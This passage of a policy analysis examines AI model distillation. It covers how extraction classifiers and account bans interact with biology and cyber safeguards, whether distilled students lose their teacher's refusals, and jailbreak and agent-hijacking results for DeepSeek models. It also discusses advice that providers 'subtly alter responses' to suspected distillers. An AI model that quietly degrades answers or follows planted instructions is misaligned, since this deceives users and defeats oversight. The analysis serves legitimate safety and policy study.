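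Anthropic stopped this research by enforcing a rule about who may use Claude. The biology classifier had allowed the research, which suggests that rivalry with foreign institutions had not widened it, since a wider classifier would probably have blocked work like this. Access rules and harm prevention can therefore affect each other.

Fable 5's early mistakes don't suggest leakage either. In the seconds0 test, the blocks were mostly in biology, chemistry and medicine, with none in mathematics, a subject that distillers often want. This is only weak evidence, because the tester asked for single-letter answers, which would be poor training data.

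### Penalties that follow the account

An account ban applies to every subject, so a red team that Anthropic bans after mistaking it for a distiller can no longer test biology and cyber safeguards. The ban could come quickly. 许 reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts over distillation, some less than two hours after an attack began, which leaves little time for a person to check.

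An extraction flag could also make the harm classifier stricter with the same account. With a blocking threshold of 1%, a request with a 0.8% probability of misuse is allowed. If the provider doubles the odds of misuse for any account with an earlier extraction flag, the probability rises to about 1.6% and the request is blocked. This would be reasonable if distillers were twice as likely to seek dangerous help, an idea that Zhipu's interest in exploits gives some support. But it would also unreasonably penalize a company that was flagged because an output template contained a field called "reasoning".

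No provider has said that it adjusts harm scores in this way. The closest documented case is an Azure customer whose account Microsoft slowed in 2025. Microsoft's notice listed a distillation violation and a biosecurity violation as examples of the same problem, so one penalty apparently covered both. But the notice doesn't show that either flag made the other classifier more sensitive. Anthropic sets tighter usage limits for accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning, which presumably slows their harmless work too.

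Anthropic's fallback system lets a commercial flag affect which harm safeguards apply, but only within a conversation. If a developer has named Claude Opus 4.8 as the fallback for Fable 5.1, an extraction refusal can send the conversation to Opus 4.8 for about an hour. Opus 4.8's safeguards, instead of Fable 5.1's, would then check any biology question asked during that hour. This would likely mean a looser check on a less capable model, which is roughly the pairing Anthropic intends.

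Government advice could give account flags greater consequences. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that American AI companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillation attempts, and that model providers, cloud platforms and API resellers share intelligence about suspects. Neither measure requires a change to a harm classifier. But if a company altered all its responses to suspected accounts, a wrongly suspected hospital or security team would get altered safety advice. Sharing intelligence could also lead a second company to suspect the same customer by mistake, even if the customer had never sent it a suspicious request.

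Account history may matter more for biology in future. Anthropic concluded from its toxin cases that a classifier can't reliably determine a user's intent in highly technical work, and that safe access will require "account and institutional signals". It hasn't specified all of these signals. If they include old extraction flags, a biologist could lose access to advanced help because a badly worded template was once flagged.

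### Statistics that mix the two

At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic said that fallbacks occurred in less than 5% of sessions. That figure combined fallbacks for cyber attacks, biology and chemistry, and distillation. In a passage quoted by thezvi, the original system card also grouped these three together and separated them from the hidden competing-model limit. After that limit became visible, Anthropic wrote in its list of changes that it was "no longer different in nature" from Fable 5's other safeguards. This described how the limit worked, not how strict it was. But a single figure shows less about each limit when it covers more of them.

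Figures that combine extraction and harm classifiers can change a harm classifier if managers use them as targets. A team might be allowed to block at most 100 honest requests in every 100,000. If the extraction classifier, which protects the company's outputs, blocks 40 honest requests, the classifiers for biology, cyber attacks and everything else can block only 60. The team may then have to raise its harm thresholds, which would let more of the dangerous requests through.

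A count of misuse can also mislead because distillation produces so many exchanges. In the September report, Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges over three months to Alibaba, whereas a dating-app scam that deceived at least 25,000 people involved about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. A manager who judged safeguards by the number of bad exchanges they stopped would put most of the effort into stopping copying, however serious the other cases were.

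Anthropic evidently has the separate numbers it needs to avoid this. It measures false positives in each category to decide whether to charge for refusals, and the 85% reduction in August covered biology alone. It also has a rate for the extraction classifier. Nothing suggests that its engineers tune harm classifiers to a combined figure, but Anthropic still doesn't regularly publish error rates for each category.

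### What would settle the question

No published evidence shows that an AI company has moved a harm threshold to stop copying or otherwise protect itself from competitors. Anthropic's separate categories and its stated reasons for each change are evidence against this. But companies don't publish their thresholds or the trade-offs behind them, so a company could make such a change without outsiders noticing. There is even less evidence about OpenAI and Google.

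A log of changes would largely show whether the aim of stopping copying had distorted a harm classifier. For each change, the company would record the old and new thresholds, the reason, and the losses it assigned to misses and wrong flags, with any loss from copying listed separately. It would also state whether the training data included requests from distillation investigations and whether account flags affect harm scores. Exact thresholds could help attackers, so an outside auditor could inspect the log in confidence and publish only the conclusions.

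The auditor could also check the log by experiment. If a cyber classifier blocked 10 of 10,000 harmless security questions before an update and 40 afterwards, although the model was the same and nobody had found a new jailbreak, the company would have to explain the difference. To test for shared penalties, the auditor could send identical biology questions from a new account and from one with several extraction flags. The auditor could also rewrite the questions in a distiller's typical template to see whether the classifier had learned to react to the format as well as the subject.

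## Is unauthorised distillation a safety problem or a commercial one?

If copying a model is dangerous in itself, a measure that stops copying is also a safety measure. AI companies argue that copying is dangerous because distillation gives the student some of the teacher's dangerous abilities without its safeguards, and the student's developer may then publish the weights for anyone to use. Anthropic also warned in February that authoritarian governments could use distilled models for cyberattacks, disinformation and mass surveillance. Governments could do this even if the weights stayed private.

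### Does dangerous ability carry over?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's experiments suggest that distillation transfers dangerous capabilities, at least in part, even when the training examples are harmless. Anthropic attributes this to general reasoning, which helps with nearly every task, but gave no figures in its September report for the gain in biological or cyber skills.

Tests of finished models are harder to interpret. According to the September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone gave it initial access. It completed one simulated attack in one of ten attempts, The Decoder reports. It also scored 32% on ExploitBench, higher than any open-weight model had scored by June, according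 to NIST, the US standards agency.

Yet Kimi K3 produced no full exploits, whereas the leading American models did so in 20 of 41 tasks. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the gap. A student model can learn from its teacher only what appears in the teacher's outputs, and Fable 5's cyber safeguards may have kept the most dangerous examples out of Moonshot's data, as they seem to have done with Zhipu's.

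It is also unclear how good these models would have been without distillation. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, a commentary for LawAI, points out that Anthropic's February report attributed far fewer exchanges to DeepSeek than to Moonshot or MiniMax, although DeepSeek's models are among China's best. That example is weaker now, because Anthropic found a much larger DeepSeek campaign in July. But exchanges from July can't explain the models DeepSeek had already released. One of them, V4 Pro, was about eight months behind the frontier in April, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). (CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is NIST's AI testing body.)

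Measuring distillation's contribution would require training the same model with and without the teacher's outputs. Only the accused companies could do this with their own models. Sokhansanj suggests that CAISI study the question more generally and check whether existing open-weight models already give the same dangerous help.

### Do refusals survive distillation?

The student never gets the teacher's classifiers, but it could in principle imitate the refusals that the teacher learned in training.

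In practice, a model trained on another model's answers often doesn't learn its teacher's caution. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment in which a general model, LLaMA-3 8B, was trained on the answers of a medical model, Meditron-7B. The researchers then sent 50 harmful medical prompts to the student, the teacher and the original LLaMA model. The student gave unsafe answers to 43, the teacher to 33 and the original model to 23. The teacher answered most of the prompts unsafely, so the student couldn't have learned much caution from it. But the student also lost some of the caution it had before the training.

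*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports the same kind of loss in several model families, even though the training tasks were harmless. The students became more useful and more willing to help with harmful requests, probably because harmless prompts gave them few refusals to imitate while training kept rewarding them for answering. The prompt template, the fixed text wrapped around each request, made the loss worse. The experiments trained only a small set of extra weights and used automated judges to decide which answers were harmful, so the size of the effect could differ in a large company's model.

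Other hidden traits can carry over. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) notes that studies of distillation usually test whether the student keeps the teacher's skills, but not its safety traits. It cites earlier work on "subliminal learning", in which a teacher passed on a trait through training data unrelated to that trait. Relying on this to spread good behaviour would be risky, since a teacher's faults could spread the same way.

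A developer who wants a safe student can train one deliberately. *SafeSteer* (2026) uses a teacher that researchers have steered to refuse almost everything. The students learned safety behaviour from it without learning to refuse harmless requests, and the researchers checked this with 805 ordinary instructions. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), however, students that learned safety from a teacher's reasoning remained less safe than the teacher, and a weak teacher could reduce a student's general usefulness by about half.

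Anthropic's claim that its safeguards "do not transfer" is therefore right about what happens by default. But a distilled model need not be unsafe, because its developer can add new safeguards. DeepSeek evidently wanted its models to show some kinds of restraint. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had Claude write censorship-safe replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train DeepSeek's own models to steer away from those subjects.

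### How well do Chinese models resist misuse?

According to NIST, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and found their protections very weak. With a common jailbreak, the most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

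The comparison isn't entirely fair. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the models' weights itself instead of using the vendors' APIs. That is possible only with open-weight models, and the American group included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, whose weights are private. DeepSeek's own service may block requests that the model would answer when run from its weights alone, but anyone who downloads the weights gets the version CAISI tested. The American group also included gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, so openness alone doesn't seem to explain the gap.

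None of this shows that distillation caused the weakness. DeepSeek may have spent less on safety. According to a report on the website of the crypto exchange MEXC, the research group Neo Research found that an old, well-known jailbreak still worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro but not on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max or Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. American agencies accuse all three companies of large-scale distillation, so the difference presumably comes from what each one did afterwards. However, resisting one old jailbreak is only weak evidence that a model is safe.

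Better evidence could arrive much faster than it has. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the government didn't release the results for months because the Commerce Department's leadership couldn't decide what to do. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 took only days to appear.

### What open release adds

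When a developer publishes a model's weights, users can run the model without a classifier and train away any remaining refusals. The developer can't stop them by closing accounts or withdrawing the model. This is the strongest part of the safety argument, and it doesn't depend on whether the developer meant any harm. In October, Anthropic said that distilled models had in practice lacked "proportionally robust safeguards".

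But the same is true of an equally capable open model whose developer never distilled anything. If open release is the main danger, a rule about dangerous models would address it more directly than a rule about copying. Open models also help defenders. When OpenAI's models broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used open-weight models to fend them off.

### The commercial argument

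The terms of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic forbid using their models to train competing ones, even if the competing model has better safeguards. In written testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) explained that the three companies considered the Chinese campaigns a breach of contract because the campaigns aimed to train competing models.

Critics also accuse the companies of a double standard. Johnson (2026) points out in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that media organisations, artists and others are suing American AI companies for training on their work without permission or payment. Sokhansanj adds that the companies relied on open-source software, published research and their users' data. AI developers also learn from one another's models. Interconnects says that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese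 open-weight models. Elon Musk testified that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies".

The most serious objection is that companies can cite safety as a respectable reason to keep competitors out, and can profit from doing so even if they sincerely believe in the danger. OpenAI and Anthropic pressed the US government to act against distillation and presented it as a national security threat, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026). Sokhansanj warns that power in the industry will become more concentrated if a few companies are allowed to learn from everyone else but nobody is allowed to learn from them.

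These arguments don't refute the safety case. A distilled model that helps someone build a weapon is no less dangerous because its teacher model was trained on copyrighted books. A contract can also serve both commercial and safety purposes, and Anthropic has long given missing safeguards as one reason for its ban.

Anthropic's best reply is that enforcing the ban costs it money. In October it said it had given up "meaningful revenue" by refusing trillions of tokens of distillers' traffic. According to 许, it also said that the industry's incentives favour doing nothing, because distillers are paying customers and defences are expensive. This is good evidence that Anthropic isn't simply maximising this year's sales, but weaker evidence of a safety motive, because a company might well turn away a customer who is using its product to build a cheaper substitute.

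The sum may also be modest. At Claude Fable 5.1's price of $10 per million input tokens, a trillion tokens would bring in $10 million, though output tokens usually cost more. Some payments came from stolen cards, and Anthropic would probably have had to return those.

The safety and commercial arguments both concern America's lead in AI. Anthropic supports export controls on advanced chips to preserve that lead, and says distillation undermines them by giving Chinese companies another way to catch up. Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that the company called for tighter controls in July, again citing distillation. Hansen (2026) argues in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* that a longer lead would give American developers time to make their models safe. That works only if they spend the time on safety, because if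 they use it to build stronger models sooner, the lead mostly benefits their shareholders.

### The American advisory

The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI is mainly about competition. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu) of distilling American models, likely with the Chinese government's awareness, and say distillation is the core of these companies' strategy. The executive summary describes the loss of "proprietary functionalities and capabilities" and a threat to "U.S. technological leadership". It makes no argument about weapons or criminal misuse of the distilled models.

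In an earlier White House memo, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in April that distillation can strip away guardrails meant to keep outputs "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The memo did not mention safeguards against biological attacks. The Chinese embassy called the memo's claims "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

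The advisory names the models that each company allegedly copied, but some of its details are inconsistent. It says DeepSeek collected data for its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, yet the list of sources includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek had already released R1 at the start of that year. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published under a licence that lets people build on it freely. These problems make the lists less reliable, but they don't disprove the main accusation, which matches what Anthropic and OpenAI have reported.

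The agencies recommend that American AI companies detect suspicious prompts, accounts and networks, for example by looking for new accounts that immediately use as much as their subscription allows. They also recommend that the companies share intelligence with other model providers, cloud platforms and resellers, and "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillation attempts so that the distiller gains less.

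The last recommendation came three months after Anthropic apologised for weakening answers without telling users, a reversal that Willison welcomed. Anthropic's hidden limit applied to a subject, whereas the agencies' recommendation is aimed at suspected distillers, but a wrongly suspected customer would be in the same position as the researchers who protested in June. The advisory says the Chinese companies run sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures. Most honest customers don't, so altered answers could mislead them for longer than they mislead the distillers.

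### What the law protects

American law gives AI companies more protection against fraud than against copying. Sokhansanj finds no good basis for calling distillation theft of intellectual property. Copyright requires a human author, so a company doesn't own answers just because its model wrote them. Copyright can protect the model's software code, but a distiller never sees that code. Patents don't help either, because learning from a model's outputs doesn't by itself use a patented method.

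A trade secret claim is more plausible, but the owner must make reasonable efforts to keep the information secret, and anyone with an account can get ordinary answers. In *Compulife Software Inc. v. Newman*, a federal appeals court allowed a claim over the mass copying of online insurance quotes, but that case involved a proprietary database and allegations of copied code. Sokhansanj accepts that full hidden reasoning traces would change the analysis, but wrote in July that there was no evidence that distillers had obtained them. In September, Anthropic reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had extracted such traces from Claude. Encrypting a model's reasoning and blocking attempts to extract it may also strengthen a company's legal position, because the company can more easily argue that it tried to keep the reasoning secret.

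Breaking the terms of service is a breach of contract, but usually not a crime. The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes unauthorised access to a computer. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to see information don't break this law merely by using it for an improper purpose. A distiller who returns under a false name after a ban, or uses a stolen API key, faces more legal risk. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had used other people's credentials on a public website to get protected records.

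Even a strong claim can be hard to enforce against a company in China. 虎嗅网's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), a Chinese analysis, adds that it is hard to prove which of a rival's abilities came from which outputs.

Rival AI companies that share information about customers and agree whom to exclude may break antitrust rules, so Sokhansanj recommends a narrow exemption for sharing intelligence about distillation. An existing exemption for cybersecurity information was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. Courts also don't seem to have settled whether competition law lets a dominant company forbid customers of its AI models to build competing ones.

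### Bills in Congress

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would use export controls and sanctions against foreign distillers. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it in April. 虎嗅网 reported in July that the whole House had passed it, but Sokhansanj, writing the same month, mentioned only the committee's vote, and Hansen was still urging Congress to pass it in mid-November. Hansen also wants the government to put the companies on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the organisations it names. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, reports that the government hadn't done so over distillation as of October.

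The AI Cyber Defense Act, a bipartisan bill from October, would direct NIST to define a distillation attack and write voluntary standards for preventing one. Its sponsors support it for different reasons. Pat Harrigan, a Republican, said that China could stay six to 12 months behind American companies at 5 to 10% of the cost, then overtake them when they ran out of money. George Whitesides, a Democrat, said that each month of lead gave another month to build safeguards.

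The bill covers organisations based in Russia, China, Iran or North Korea, or directed by companies there, and lets NIST's director name others. Model safety is not a criterion. A Chinese developer with excellent safeguards would be covered, while xAI, whose owner admitted in court to distilling OpenAI's models, would not. The bill therefore makes much more sense as a policy on foreign rivals than as one on unsafe AI.

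### Three questions for each measure

No company or agency seems to have published a test for separating safety measures from commercial ones, but three questions help distinguish them. Does the measure depend on how dangerous the request is? Would it exempt a rival with strong safeguards? Would the company keep it if it had no competitors but still faced criminals and hostile governments? The answers in the table are judgements based on how each measure works.

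| Measure | Depends on danger? | Exempts a safe rival? | Kept without competitors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology classifier | Yes | Doesn't target rivals | Yes |
| Bans on fraudulent accounts | No | No | Yes |
| Hidden reasoning | No | No | Partly |
| Extraction classifier | No | No | Probably, but less strict |
| Competing-model limit | No | No | Probably not |
| Altered answers for suspected distillers | No | No | Probably not |

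Only the biology classifier responds to the danger of the request, but the other measures may also serve safety. If Anthropic is right that harmless reasoning examples also improve dangerous skills, the risk comes from the collection of examples as a whole, and a check on individual requests would miss it. Bans on fraudulent accounts don't depend on danger either, and any business would want to stop people from paying with stolen cards.

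Suppose a competitor offered to keep its student model's weights private, run its own harm classifiers and let CAISI test the model before release. If missing safeguards were the whole problem, the teacher's owner would have little reason to refuse. Yet the terms of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google ban such distillation regardless of safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) says developers may still authorise distillation in select cases, such as adapting a model for the life sciences.

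Such an exemption would carry practical risks, since the competitor could publish the weights later or drop its classifiers once it had the data. But a contract could forbid both, and the companies already rely on contracts to forbid distillation.

A company with no competitors would still have OpenAI's monitoring and safety reasons for hiding its model's reasoning. It would also have some reason to keep an extraction classifier, since a criminal group could distil a model too. But few such groups could afford to train on millions of exchanges, so the company might accept a looser classifier that blocked fewer honest developers.

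The competing-model limit is the hardest to defend as a safety measure. It blocks work on pretraining or chip design because of the subject, regardless of the customer's safety record. Almost by definition, it would serve little purpose if there were no competing models. If Anthropic replied that faster AI development is itself dangerous, it would still face Jeremy Howard's objection that the limit exempts Anthropic's own research.
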